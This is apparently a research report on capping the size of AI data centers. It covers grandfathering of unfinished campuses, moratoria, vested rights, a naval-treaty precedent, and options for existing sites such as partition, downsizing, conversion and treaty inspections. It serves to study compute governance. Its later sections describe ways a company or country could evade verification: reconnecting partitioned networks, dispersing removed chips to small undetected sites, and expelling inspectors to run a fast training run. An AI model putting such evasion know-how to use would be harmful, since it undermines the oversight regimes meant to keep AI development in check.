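To hold effective compute constant, the power cap would have to fall by three quarters each year. The existing gigawatt campuses took 16 to 29 months to go from land clearing to 1 GW, and the cap would shrink by a factor of 6 to 28 in that time. Nobody would start a large campus under that schedule, so in practice it would ban them. If the cap halved each year instead, effective compute at the largest legal site would still double annually. That is far slower than the present tenfold growth, and owners could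 adapt by closing or moving one building at a time.

Owners also have to believe that a schedule will be kept, and the late withdrawal of the diffusion rule's export quotas gives them a reason to doubt it. Owners who expect a cap's later steps to be withdrawn too will build as if those steps did not exist, and then argue that enforcing them would destroy their investment.

The steps could depend on progress in safety instead of dates. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits and not pass each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone. He would set the limits by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan welcomes the exchange of such data but points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns afterward. Under a similar rule, a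 facility cap would stay fixed or fall until the milestone was met, then rise. This would address the fear that a cap would cause a needless permanent loss better than fixed dates would, but someone would have to decide when the milestone had been met, and owners with half-empty buildings would press for that decision to come early.

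## How to treat sites under construction when a cap takes effect

If a cap took effect now, many of the large American projects would be only partly built. Its drafters would need to set a cut-off date and decide how far along construction must be by then for a building to be exempt, or "grandfathered".

### What owners have spent at each stage

A large project passes through roughly nine stages. The order varies, and owners often sign contracts for equipment long before the building is ready for it.

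| Stage | Main spending | What the owner could recover after a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Purchase, surveys | Most of it, by selling the land |
| Permits | Studies, fees, lawyers | Almost nothing, but the sums are small |
| Financing | Fees, interest | Money not yet drawn |
| Grid agreement | Deposits, a share of substations and lines | Some deposits |
| Foundations | Earthworks, concrete | Almost nothing |
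| Shell | Steel, walls, roof | Part, if the building suits another use |
| Power and cooling | Transformers, generators, chillers | Much of the equipment, by resale |
| Chips | Servers, networking | Most, by moving them to smaller sites |
| Operation | Staff, electricity | Nothing already spent |

At Epoch AI's rates per GW, the first phase of Meta's Hyperion campus would cost:

construction: 1.632 GW × $12 billion = $19.6 billion

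computing hardware: 1.632 GW × $26 billion = $42.4 billion

If a government stopped Meta's construction just before the chips arrived, Meta would have spent at most a third of the total, so the delivery of chips is the most expensive step. But money spent on foundations and other construction is harder to recover, because chips are the easiest part to move.

If a cap stopped construction at Hyperion, lenders and the local utility's customers could lose money even if Meta moved every chip elsewhere. The Next Web reports that a $27 billion deal with Wall Street keeps most of the site's debt off Meta's balance sheet, and the utility is building gas plants for the site.

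### Cut-off rules applied to three sites

Suppose a cap of 1,000 MW of IT power had taken effect on November 30, 2026. Owners could finish buildings that passed the test as planned, but could otherwise build only up to the cap. The table shows the largest size, in megawatts, that each of three unfinished sites could reach under each test. It assumes that the owners have the main permits for their tracked plans and that work has begun on all of Hyperion's first phase.

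| Test | Hyperion | Fairwater Wisconsin | Stargate Shackelford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit issued | 1,632 | 2,263 | 1,400 |
| Construction begun anywhere on the site | 1,632 | 2,263 | 1,400 |
| Construction begun, building by building | 1,632 | 1,000 to 2,263 | 980 to 1,400 |
| Building powered | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 |
| Chips installed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 |
| Running by December 31, 2027 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 |
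| Running by June 30, 2028 | 1,632 | 2,263 | 980 |

A permit is easy to check, but a project needs several kinds, and the law would have to specify which one counts. A permit also costs little compared with what it protects. At Fairwater, Microsoft may already have permission for more buildings than the tracked plan includes.

Satellite images can show when construction starts. But if clearing a field counts as a start, an owner can protect a whole campus from the cap by doing only that. The legal definition can also change. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) notes that the EPA may redefine "begin actual construction" in its permit rules. A rule based on the start of construction also has to cover work that stops, as it did on Fairwater's second phase in January 2025.

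Testing each building separately is stricter. In April 2026, Cleanview found five buildings under construction at Shackelford and foundations for two more. Those seven would total 980 MW, which fits under the cap, so the test matters only for the last three. At Fairwater, the result depends on nine smaller buildings where Microsoft was still leveling the ground in May.

The tests for power and chips give the same result at these sites today because only Fairwater has anything running. Their results would differ for a building with electricity but few servers. Infrared video can show from outside whether a building is running, while a chip count requires access to the building. Under either test, the three owners would have to give up 2.3 GW of planned capacity. If they had finished all the construction when the cap took effect, about $28 billion of it would be stranded, but they could still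 cancel or redirect $60 billion of computing hardware. They have spent far less than that so far.

A deadline for completion is simple but arbitrary. Moving it from the end of 2027 to mid-2028 would allow another 1.9 GW at Hyperion and Fairwater. Epoch AI's opening dates are often wrong by several months, so nobody can say today which owners a deadline in that period would favor.

### The rush to build

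Any test announced in advance gives owners a reason to pass it before the cut-off date. How much they can speed up depends on what the test requires. Filing an application takes weeks, while building a gigawatt campus from cleared land takes 16 months or more. But an owner with a roofed building is much closer to passing. By Epoch AI's 150-day rule, half a year's notice could be enough if the chips and power supply were ready. In September, Shackelford had five roofed buildings, with a total of 700 MW planned for them.

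Seattle passed a one-year moratorium on large data centers in June 2026, but two projects that had already entered the permit process can go ahead. Together they would add nearly 100 MW of peak demand in a city that uses 1,100 MW on average, according to *Seattle’s Historic Moratorium Didn’t Stop This Data Center* (Krieg, 2026). The law firm WilmerHale now advises developers to get key permits early and document their spending in case a moratorium comes later (*Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*).

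One remedy is to backdate the cut-off to the day the government announced the cap, so that anyone who builds after that day does so at their own risk. The announcement has to be credible, though. Backdating the cut-off to the first bill introduced would punish owners for ignoring a proposal that few people expected to pass.

A government can also order an immediate standstill while it settles the details. This stops the rush if officials enforce it, but it costs owners revenue for as long as it lasts. Owners can survive some delay. *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* (Patel, Ontiveros and Barkin, 2025) reports that Microsoft slowed 1.5 GW of its own building projects in 2025 without being ordered to.

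The last remedy is to survey every site on the same day and freeze each one's computing capacity at the level found. Owners could still finish walls and roofs, but they would gain nothing by rushing to install more chips.

The best approach for a cap near a gigawatt is probably to announce it, survey the sites the same day, and allow no new chips until the rules are settled. Owners could then finish buildings that had foundations on the survey date, within a fixed period. That would protect most of the money owners can't recover, but not bare land. It would also allow all of Hyperion's first phase, which someone who considers 1.6 GW dangerous would not accept.

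### S. 4214 and the moratoria of 2025 and 2026

S. 4214, the U.S. Senate bill for a national moratorium, has no exemption for unfinished sites, even those a week from opening. From the day it became law, construction or upgrading of AI data centers "may not commence or proceed", so work already under way would have to stop. Hyperion and Shackelford would have to stop before any computers were running, and Fairwater could keep running what was already in operation but add nothing.

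Installing chips in a finished building would almost certainly count as construction or upgrading too, because the bill's definition of a data center includes server racks. The bill doesn't say whether an owner may replace a failed chip or make a half-built structure weatherproof. The freeze starts only on enactment, so owners could keep building during the months Congress debated the bill.

State and local rules have mostly been gentler. Charlotte's 150-day pause exempted projects with valid building permits and complete applications (The Real Deal, *Charlotte giving red light to data center projects for 150 days*, 2026). Oregon stopped granting one kind of tax break but let projects that already had approval keep it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide*, 2026).

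New York's order of July 14, 2026 pauses discretionary state environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more, including expansions. It exempts applications that the state had declared complete before that date, and does not affect local permits (Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026)). Developers would find it harder to rush to meet this test than Seattle's, because officials decide whether an application is complete. Davis Polk suggests that clients consider redesigning projects to stay below 50 MW. The order does not address permit renewals for projects under construction, according to Kosek and Lee's *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (2026). Few owners were in that position, since in May only one of the 51 large projects seeking a grid connection in the state was under construction (Bisnow's *Data Center Moratorium On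 Gov. Hochul's Desk*).

According to McGuireWoods' *Data Center Legislation* (2026), Governor Mills vetoed Maine's moratorium because it did not exempt a $550 million project in the town of Jay, and the legislature failed to override her. Pennsylvania, by contrast, removed data centers from its fast-track permit program, including projects it had already admitted.

Texas tried something close to a standstill on August 3, when Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals for connecting data centers to the grid until the state had audited them (Foley & Lardner, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026). In September he extended the pause to environmental permits. Two watchdog groups then found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after that order, including at least six stormwater permits, which developers need before they clear and grade land (Baddour, *Texas Continued Permitting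 Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*, 2026). The state's environmental regulator suspended those permits after the groups published their findings (Foxhall, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*, 2026). It also took its online application system offline, but its handling of air emissions certifications seemed unchanged (Larned, *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data center-related reviews appear unchanged*, 2026). By November 19 Texas had resumed reviewing environmental permits. A standstill on construction would have to list every approval that lets work continue, including those that officials grant almost automatically.

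By August 2026 local governments had passed over 530 laws to ban or restrict data centers, according to Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*. But SemiAnalysis checked about 21 GW of projects in areas with moratoria and found that only about 2.3 GW was likely to be delayed. The moratoria did not affect the rest because they did not cover the project's site, permit or timing (Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*).

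Pauses abroad also spared projects that already had approval. Singapore stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to early 2022, but Facebook kept building one it had already announced. Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped offering new connections around Dublin from about 2022 but honored the contracts it had signed. Data centers' share of the country's metered electricity still rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024. If a cap exempted every project with a signed grid agreement, the largest sites could keep growing for years.

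### Vested rights

Under the vested-rights doctrine in American zoning law, a developer may finish a project under the old rules if it was far enough along when they changed. In most states this requires a valid permit and substantial spending in good faith reliance on it. Courts can be strict about the permit. In *Avco v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), California's supreme court ruled against a developer that had spent over $2 million on grading and utilities but had no building permit. In Washington State, a complete application for a building permit is enough to keep a project under the old rules, which gives developers a reason to rush to file, like the rush in Seattle.

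A case in North Carolina will test the doctrine on a large data center. The developer ECO TIP West says it relied on a zoning permit and spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW site in Chatham County before the county imposed a moratorium. At Epoch AI's rate, a site of that size would cost up to $28.5 billion, of which $11 million is less than 0.05%. If the court finds that spending substantial, a developer could protect a giant campus very early and for little money.

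Developers can also challenge a county's authority to impose a moratorium. Hill County, Texas, rescinded its moratorium after two weeks, when a developer sued for $100 million and argued that Texas counties generally have no zoning power. According to WilmerHale, the developer dropped the suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees.

The doctrine mainly restrains state and local governments. Congress could set a different test for a federal cap, subject to the Constitution's limits on taking private property. It might still borrow the idea that protection depends on both permission and real spending.

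### The Washington Naval Treaty

The closest precedent for a size cap on unfinished projects is the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning or building larger battleships than any they had. They agreed with France and Italy that no capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) would exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. To make the figures comparable, the treaty defined a "standard" displacement, which counted a ship's crew and ammunition but not its fuel. It also capped each navy's total capital ship tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

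US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes had opened the conference in November 1921 by offering to scrap 15 American ships under construction, on which his government had spent more than $300 million. He asked Britain and Japan to make cuts too, and proposed that nobody start a new capital ship for ten years. His plan covered 66 ships built or being built, totaling almost 1.9 million tons.

Japan objected to one ship on Hughes's list, the battleship *Mutsu*. Hughes counted it as unfinished, but Japan had commissioned it on October 24, less than three weeks before the conference opened. The Japanese delegates said that the ship was complete and that schoolchildren had helped pay for it. American and British officials doubted that it was ready. If Japan kept *Mutsu*, it would have two ships with 16-inch guns, while the United States would have one and Britain would have none.

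The negotiators settled the matter by letting each country have new ships if it gave up older ones. Japan kept *Mutsu* and gave up an older battleship, *Settsu*. The United States finished *Colorado* and *West Virginia* and scrapped two older ships, *Delaware* and *North Dakota*. Britain could build two new ships within the 35,000-ton limit, which became *Nelson* and *Rodney*, and agreed to give up four older ones when they were ready. A third American ship, *Washington*, was about three quarters finished when work stopped. The navy sank it as a target in 1924.

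Some of the other hulls became aircraft carriers. The treaty limited carriers to 27,000 tons but let each country build two of up to 33,000, using ships it would otherwise have to scrap. The United States converted the battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which were about a third complete. American planners estimated that each conversion would cost $22.4 million and a new carrier $27.1 million. The conversion was cheaper only if they ignored the $6.7 million already spent on each hull, which was right because that money could not be recovered. Japan chose *Akagi* and *Amagi*, but an earthquake wrecked *Amagi*'s hull in 1923, so Japan converted the unfinished battleship *Kaga* instead.

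Britain also kept HMS *Hood*, a battlecruiser completed in 1920 that the treaty listed at 41,200 tons, above the 35,000-ton limit. The limit applied to ships that a country built or acquired, while a separate list named the existing ships it could keep, including *Hood*. The treaty restricted changes to the listed ships but allowed up to 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack.

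### How well the comparison holds

Like the drafters of a facility cap, the naval negotiators had to deal with rivals that had spent large sums on unfinished projects, and any general cut-off rule would have favored one of them. The dispute over whether the Japanese battleship *Mutsu* was complete shows how much can depend on the definition of "finished". The treaty named individual ships instead of relying on a general rule. A 1,000 MW cap could likewise name individual sites, since only six tracked sites are due to exceed it by mid-2028. For example, Meta might be allowed to finish Hyperion's first phase in return for closing older capacity elsewhere. A 20 MW cap would affect hundreds of sites, which would make a negotiated list impractical.

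The comparison is weaker on ownership, because governments owned the warships and could agree to cancel them, while private companies own the data centers and can sue or demand payment. An exchange is also harder when the owner of the new site has no old capacity to give up or has promised its old capacity to a tenant.

The limits on each navy's total tonnage matter even more. A country that gave up one oversized battleship could not simply replace it with three smaller ones, because those counted toward its total. A cap on facility size alone would let Meta replace a 4 GW campus with four 1 GW campuses. The naval treaty had a similar gap for cruisers. It limited each one to 10,000 tons but not how many a country could have, and the navies soon began competing to build cruisers of that size.

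The owner of an exempt campus could also more than double its compute by replacing the chips, without using more power, whereas Britain could not have doubled *Hood*'s guns within the same hull. An exemption for a named site would therefore need a limit in H100e as well as in megawatts.

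## What can be done with existing sites above the cap

Amazon's New Carlisle campus, with 1,037 MW of IT power, would be 537 MW over a 500 MW cap. The government could exempt the campus (grandfathering), divide its network into parts that each comply (partition), make it smaller (downsizing) or restrict what its chips compute (conversion). The table shows what each choice would leave running. The costs are calculated from Epoch AI's flat rates per GW.

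| Option | IT power | Compute (H100e) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional exemption | 1,037 MW, rising to 1,925 MW in 2028 | 818,000, rising to 1,746,000 | None for Amazon |
| Exemption frozen at present size | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | The planned expansion |
| Partition | 1,037 MW in three parts | 303,000 in the largest part | New cabling, slower large jobs |
| Downsizing | 500 MW | about 410,000 | $6.4 billion of idle buildings, $14.0 billion of hardware to move |
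| Conversion | 1,037 MW | 818,000, none for training | The use of the site for training |

### Grandfathering

An exemption changes nothing at the site on the day it starts. Its later effect depends on the conditions.

An unconditional exemption would let Amazon finish the 14 buildings it has begun. Epoch AI expects those buildings to bring the campus to nearly four times the cap by March 2028. An inspector would only need to check that the site was on the exempt list.

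A freeze holds a site at its size on the baseline date, so inspectors need a record of what was there on that date to enforce it. The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require each country to list the location, type, number and network links of its chips, with serial numbers where they exist, and to update the list every 90 days.

An exemption can also have an end date, which gives the owner time to earn back its investment. This is called amortization in American zoning law. In *City of Los Angeles v. Gage* (1954), a California appeals court upheld a rule that gave a plumbing business five years to leave a residential area. If AI data centers earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, New Carlisle's total revenue would equal its $39.3 billion capital cost in three to four years, not counting the cost of electricity and staff, so an exemption of about five years might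 be fair to Amazon. But in the last year, Amazon and Anthropic would both have good commercial reasons to ask for an extension.

Finally, the government can let a site stay above the cap on the condition that the owner accepts monitoring, so the owner gives up some privacy instead of capacity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI hardware by how ready they are. It puts physical inspection in the top group, "currently deployable", though inspections take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring.

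Every version of an exemption for existing sites favors incumbents. Under a 500 MW cap, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft would each own a site that no competitor could legally build. Their tenants would benefit too, and a newcomer that needed a large site would have to rent from one of the five. An annual fee for each exempt megawatt would recover some of this advantage for the public. If the exemption belonged to the company and ended when it sold the site, owners would at least be unable to sell the exemption.

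### Replacing chips under a frozen limit

A freeze has to allow some replacement because chips fail. SpaceDaily cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9%. New Carlisle has roughly 1.2 million chips, so at that rate Amazon would replace about 110,000 a year. If the rules banned replacement, the site would gradually lose all its compute. If they allowed any replacement within the same power limit, its compute could grow a great deal.

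The next table shows what New Carlisle could hold at 1,037 MW with newer chips. The ratios come from Epoch AI's estimates for New Carlisle and its figures for Lake Mariner and the second phase of QTS Cedar Rapids.

| Chips | H100e per MW | New Carlisle at 1,037 MW (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Present chips | 790 | 818,000 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 1,045 | 1,080,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | 1,395 | 1,450,000 |
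| Nvidia Rubin | 2,540 | 2,640,000 |

The last row is probably out of reach without new cooling, because Amazon's standard buildings are air-cooled and Epoch AI expects that design to become less viable as racks draw more power. But even Amazon's next chip would add about a third. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy efficient each year, which would double the compute of a power-limited site every two years. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar has also bought about 49% more chip performance each year since 2023.

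A freeze measured in H100e prevents this growth and could also remove the campus's need for an exemption. With Rubin chips, its 818,000 H100e would need only about 320 MW, well below the 500 MW cap. The law would have to specify whether the freeze still applies at that point, because an ordinary 500 MW site full of Rubin chips could have 1.27 million H100e, about 55% more than New Carlisle has now. If the general cap is in megawatts, a formerly exempt site should probably keep its separate limit on compute.

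Inspectors would enforce this limit by counting the chips of each model and multiplying by that model's rated speed. This calculation would leave out speed gains from better software. According to an analysis by the research firm Alpine Macro, such gains can make Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chip two to three times as fast as it was originally (reported in Fortune, 2025).

### Partition

Partitioning a site leaves every chip in place but limits how many can work on one job. At New Carlisle, the chips communicate through two networks. Amazon puts 16 Trainium2 chips in each server and uses very fast cables called NeuronLinks to join four servers into a 64-chip "UltraServer". The second network, the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), connects UltraServers within and between buildings. Partitioning the site at a 500 MW cap would cut only the EFA links between groups of buildings.

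New Carlisle would need three parts, because two parts of 500 MW can hold only 1,000 MW. Using Epoch AI's figures for each group of buildings, they could be:

| Part | Buildings | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 7 | 398 MW | 300,000 |
| B | 8 to 11, 17 and 18 | 355 MW | 303,000 |
| C | 12 to 16 | 284 MW | 215,000 |

Splitting an existing site's network into three parts would satisfy the cap only if the law defined a facility by its network. If the law used distance or ownership instead, the three parts would still count as one site.

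The idea of separating chips by network depends on training moving far more data than serving users does. In the most common way of splitting a training run, each group of chips (a "pod") holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own share of the training text. At each step, the pods calculate how every parameter should change, exchange these values (called gradients), and apply the average. Each exchange is therefore about as large as the model itself. To serve users, a pod only has to receive their text and send back answers.

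Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate the difference for Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. They assume pods of 128 H100s, two bytes for each gradient, a training step every 6.2 seconds and 17 bits for each token of text:

training: 405 billion × 2 bytes / 6.2 s = 131 GB per second, in each direction

serving: 40,000 tokens per second × 17 bits = 85 KB per second

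In this example, training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as serving, but the gap is shrinking because researchers are developing training methods for slow connections. Scher and Thiergart think these methods could already reduce the traffic about 10,000-fold, to 13 MB per second, which is still about 150 times what serving needs. They suggest a limit of 1 megabit per second for each pod. Loading the model at that speed would take 75 days, so inspectors would have to allow faster transfers occasionally.

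A bandwidth limit works for small pods but not for parts as large as those in the table. Serving traffic grows with the number of chips, while the gradients that two parts exchange in training depend on the size of the model. A part with 300,000 H100e would need about 200 MB per second to serve users at Scher and Thiergart's rate, while training a Llama-sized model across the three parts with the newer methods might need only 13 MB per second. Larger models would need more, but training would no longer need far more bandwidth than serving, as it does at 128 chips. A limit on bandwidth between parts would therefore do little by itself, and inspectors would need evidence of what the traffic contained.

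Published work on verification is fairly cautious. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends in-person audits, surveillance cameras, cable inspections and tamper-resistant enclosures to keep clusters at their permitted size, but expects modest benefits that may shrink quickly as training over slow links improves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes pods whose outside connection a regulator could adjust to match what the owner is permitted to do. Ansari considers limits on a facility's cabling feasible in the near term, but calls limits built into chips speculative. He also notes that nobody has calculated what bandwidth would block frontier training and still allow legitimate scientific computing.

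Amazon would lose little by cutting the links compared with losing half the campus. At 40% utilization, the largest part could perform 10^26 operations in just under five days, compared with just under two for the whole campus. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations. But this short delay is also the main argument against partition. If the aim is to stop anyone from training a more capable model, a five-day run is hardly better than a two-day run. The owner could also undo the partition by reconnecting the cables. Scher and Thiergart see this as an advantage, because governments could relax the limits if large training runs became safe, but a country that left an agreement could remove them just as easily.

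### Downsizing

Amazon could meet the cap by switching off or removing 537 MW of computing equipment. It would probably keep its two newest buildings, which have the most compute per megawatt, and six or seven of the older ones. It would lose about 405,000 H100e of compute.

An operator can switch chips off quickly, but can switch them back on just as quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that concentrating chips in one facility helps, because the operator can cut their power from a single point. An owner could also keep all the chips running at lower power, but a modest cut in power usually slows a chip by a smaller percentage, so the site's compute would fall by less than its power use.

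Meters are simple to read, but they have to be in the right place. A limit of 600 MW at the substation would hold the site to 500 MW of IT power on a hot day but allow 550 MW in cool weather if the overhead fell to 9%. New Carlisle relies heavily on outside air for cooling, so inspectors would want meters on the supply to the computers as well as at the substation.

Removing the chips is harder to reverse and costs more. Amazon could use them elsewhere, but new buildings for 537 MW would cost another $6.4 billion and could take about two years. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by SpaceDaily, estimates that chips lose 85 to 90% of their market value within three to four years. At that rate, chips stored for two years would lose roughly 60 to 80% of their initial value. Alpine Macro argues that demand for older chips remains strong because companies can use them to serve users. But that demand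 helps only if the chips are running, so Amazon would do much better to move them into existing buildings below the cap than to wait for new ones.

The owners of such buildings and anyone looking for cheap used chips would gain. Rivals with sites under 500 MW would also gain, because Amazon would lose its size advantage without any loss to them.

The removed chips could also be used to violate the agreement that required their removal. If reconnected, 405,000 H100e running at 40% utilization could perform 10^26 operations in three and a half days. They would be much harder to find if they were spread over many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e, but might miss smaller ones. Of the three enforcement tasks they identify (controlling known facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones), they expect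 the last to become unworkable first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. Existing records could not replace a count of the chips. The Epoch AI data they cite trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a specific company, and the attribution of the other 4.5 million is less certain.

A downsizing order should therefore cover the chips until they reach another monitored site or are destroyed. Without a count, the government could know less about the chips after downsizing than it did when they were all in Indiana. The MIRI draft would require 14 days' notice of any transfer, approval from the treaty's technical body and a chance for inspectors to watch. Broken or surplus chips would count as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction, and owners could not sell the parts without permission. Such rules need little new technology.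 Ansari rates a chip registry as feasible in the near term, along with software that checks a chip's location by timing its replies to servers at known places. He cites an estimate that the location system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

### Conversion

Conversion keeps the site at full size and restricts what it may compute. In the mildest version, the owner promises to serve existing models and not to train new ones. This promise would require little physical change to the site. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reports that most of the chips in Project Rainier, the group of Amazon sites that includes New Carlisle, serve users. Anthropic switches some of them to training in the evening and pauses those runs during the day, when demand rises. A site that already switches between serving and training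 every day could break the promise in a few hours.

Changing the network would make the restriction firmer. Amazon (2024) says a single UltraServer can serve models with a trillion parameters. New Carlisle has about 19,000 UltraServers, each equal to roughly 42 H100s. Amazon could keep the NeuronLinks inside each UltraServer and replace the fast EFA network between them with connections that carry little more than text. This would partition the site at a much smaller scale, where training and serving traffic still differ greatly. One UltraServer alone would need about nine months to reach 10^24 operations, the MIRI draft's ceiling for training. Some models may run efficiently only across several UltraServers, in which case the isolated groups would have to be larger.

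Inspectors could also check the computing work a site does. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that intercepts every link between a data center and the outside world. It would give inspectors only hashes, short codes calculated from the data, so they could later check a company's records against the codes without collecting its customers' messages. Inspectors could then rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart warn that this requires a computing site that both sides trust, which would be hard for rival governments to agree on.

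Automatic methods are less reliable when the owner has a reason to mislead. Ansari describes classifiers that recognize AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but the tests took place in cooperative cloud environments. He says cryptographic proof of what a company trained still needs research. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often make up for missing technology, so any conversion would at first depend mostly on people in the building.

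A site could instead switch to work other than AI. If the AI chips stayed, inspectors would have a new problem, because they could not tell AI training from a climate simulation by power readings alone. If Amazon replaced the chips with ordinary cloud servers, inspectors could easily check the change, and it would be hard to reverse. The buildings would keep much of their value, about $12.4 billion at Epoch AI's rate, and their air cooling suits ordinary servers. But about $27 billion of AI hardware would have to move, which would raise all the same problems as downsizing, at twice the scale.

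Under the restriction to serving, users would keep their AI services and Amazon would keep most of its business. Companies that already had a good model would benefit most. How long they kept their advantage would depend on how the law defined "existing". If New Carlisle could run only models from before the cut-off date, its services would fall behind as competitors trained new models on 500 MW sites. If it could run any lawfully trained model, Anthropic could train new models elsewhere and serve them from New Carlisle, and the restriction would affect the company much less.

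### The MIRI plan for existing data centers

The MIRI draft would apply something close to conversion to every large AI site in the countries that joined. Amazon would still own New Carlisle, and the site would keep all 1,037 MW because the draft sets no maximum size. Within 120 days, governments would register and begin monitoring all but the smallest groups of chips. Inspectors would have continuous access to the site, supported by tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. The chips could run existing AI models, do other computing or do the limited training that the treaty allows. The owner would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and inspectors would keep checking that those chips stayed off.

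Smaller clusters might have to move into larger data centers, where their owners would use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't think this is too much to ask, since cloud customers already work that way. The notes to the draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describe a possible staged version, in which governments would bring sites above 100,000 H100e under monitoring in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. This would match the pace at which inspectors could work but give a dishonest government more time to hide chips.

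Chips would be gathered in declared sites because current chips are not secure enough for remote monitoring. Gathering them also makes them easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect the technology for secure remote monitoring to take two to five years to develop, and hope that fitting it to existing chips would take another one or two. After that, the chips might no longer need to be in declared sites.

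The draft leaves the chips running because existing AI is useful and because access to chips gives countries a reason to join. The drafters considered destroying the chips but decided that the extra safety did not clearly justify it, since they believe inspectors can track chips and check their use. They cite American precedents for continuous inspection of private businesses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and meat companies cannot slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present.

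Koopmanschap and Barten agree that such a regime would be technically sufficient for the facilities it covers, because a complete shutdown remains possible if all other checks fail. Of the eight proposals they compare, seven include on-site inspectors, but only the MIRI draft calls for gathering chips into monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten did not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, which could well determine whether a government lets foreign inspectors into a site like New Carlisle.

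The most serious objection is that a country could break the agreement quickly. If the US government expelled the inspectors and the network was intact, New Carlisle could reach the treaty's training ceiling in under half an hour, and 10^26 operations in less than two days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and note that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments shut down both the chips and the factories that make them. They are optimistic that verification and a credible threat of enforcement would deter cheating. That is plausible for a country that fears the response, but other governments would have very little time to respond. Dividing the site into small pods would give them more time, because the country would have to rebuild the network between thousands of UltraServers before it could start a large run.

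Another objection is that running a model can be dangerous, not only training one. Scher and colleagues write that checking whether anyone is training a new AI is much easier than checking that an existing one is not doing harmful work, such as research toward superintelligence. In August 2025, they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Models have since become considerably better at AI research, so that judgment is weaker now. Inspections could also expose trade secrets or military work. The draft allows lighter physical access at sensitive sites, though it acknowledges that unequal treatment could look unfair.

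### Compensation and US takings law

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could gather chips by taking them this way. Most of the options above would instead restrict how owners use their property, which American courts treat differently from seizure.

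If the government confiscated Amazon's surplus chips, it would almost certainly have to pay for them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a rule requiring raisin growers to hand over part of their crop was a taking. Compensation normally depends on market value when the property is taken. Because chips lose a large part of their value every year, the choice of date could change the compensation by billions of dollars.

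How courts would treat a limit on use is harder to predict. Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), they consider the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. The railroad company that owned Grand Central Terminal lost that case after the city stopped it from building an office tower above the station. Owners have a much stronger claim under the Supreme Court's decision in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) if a rule removes all economically beneficial use of their land. New Carlisle would still have a working 500 MW data center, so Amazon would probably have to argue under *Penn Central*.

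The owner's best argument would be that it built the campus lawfully, at enormous cost, before the cap existed. The government would answer that it was preventing a public danger. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Kansas to ban brewing without paying a brewer whose buildings then lost most of their value. It is uncertain how a court would weigh these arguments for an AI data center, especially if experts disagreed about the danger.

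A government that wants to monitor an existing site would be on safer legal ground if it offered an exemption from the cap in return for inspections than if it ordered the owner to admit inspectors. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that California had to pay farm owners if it let union organizers onto their land. But the Court also said that governments can generally require inspections as a condition of a permit or other benefit.

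Congress could pay owners even if the Constitution did not require it. At New Carlisle, paying for the idle buildings would cost $6.4 billion, and buying the surplus hardware would add $14.0 billion. Across all five sites above 500 MW, the buildings would cost about $23 billion and the hardware another $49 billion or so. Lost revenue could soon exceed the value of the buildings, since 537 MW might earn $5 billion to $6 billion a year. Payment would reduce opposition to the cap, but it should cover only work done before the cap is announced, or it would add to the rush to build.

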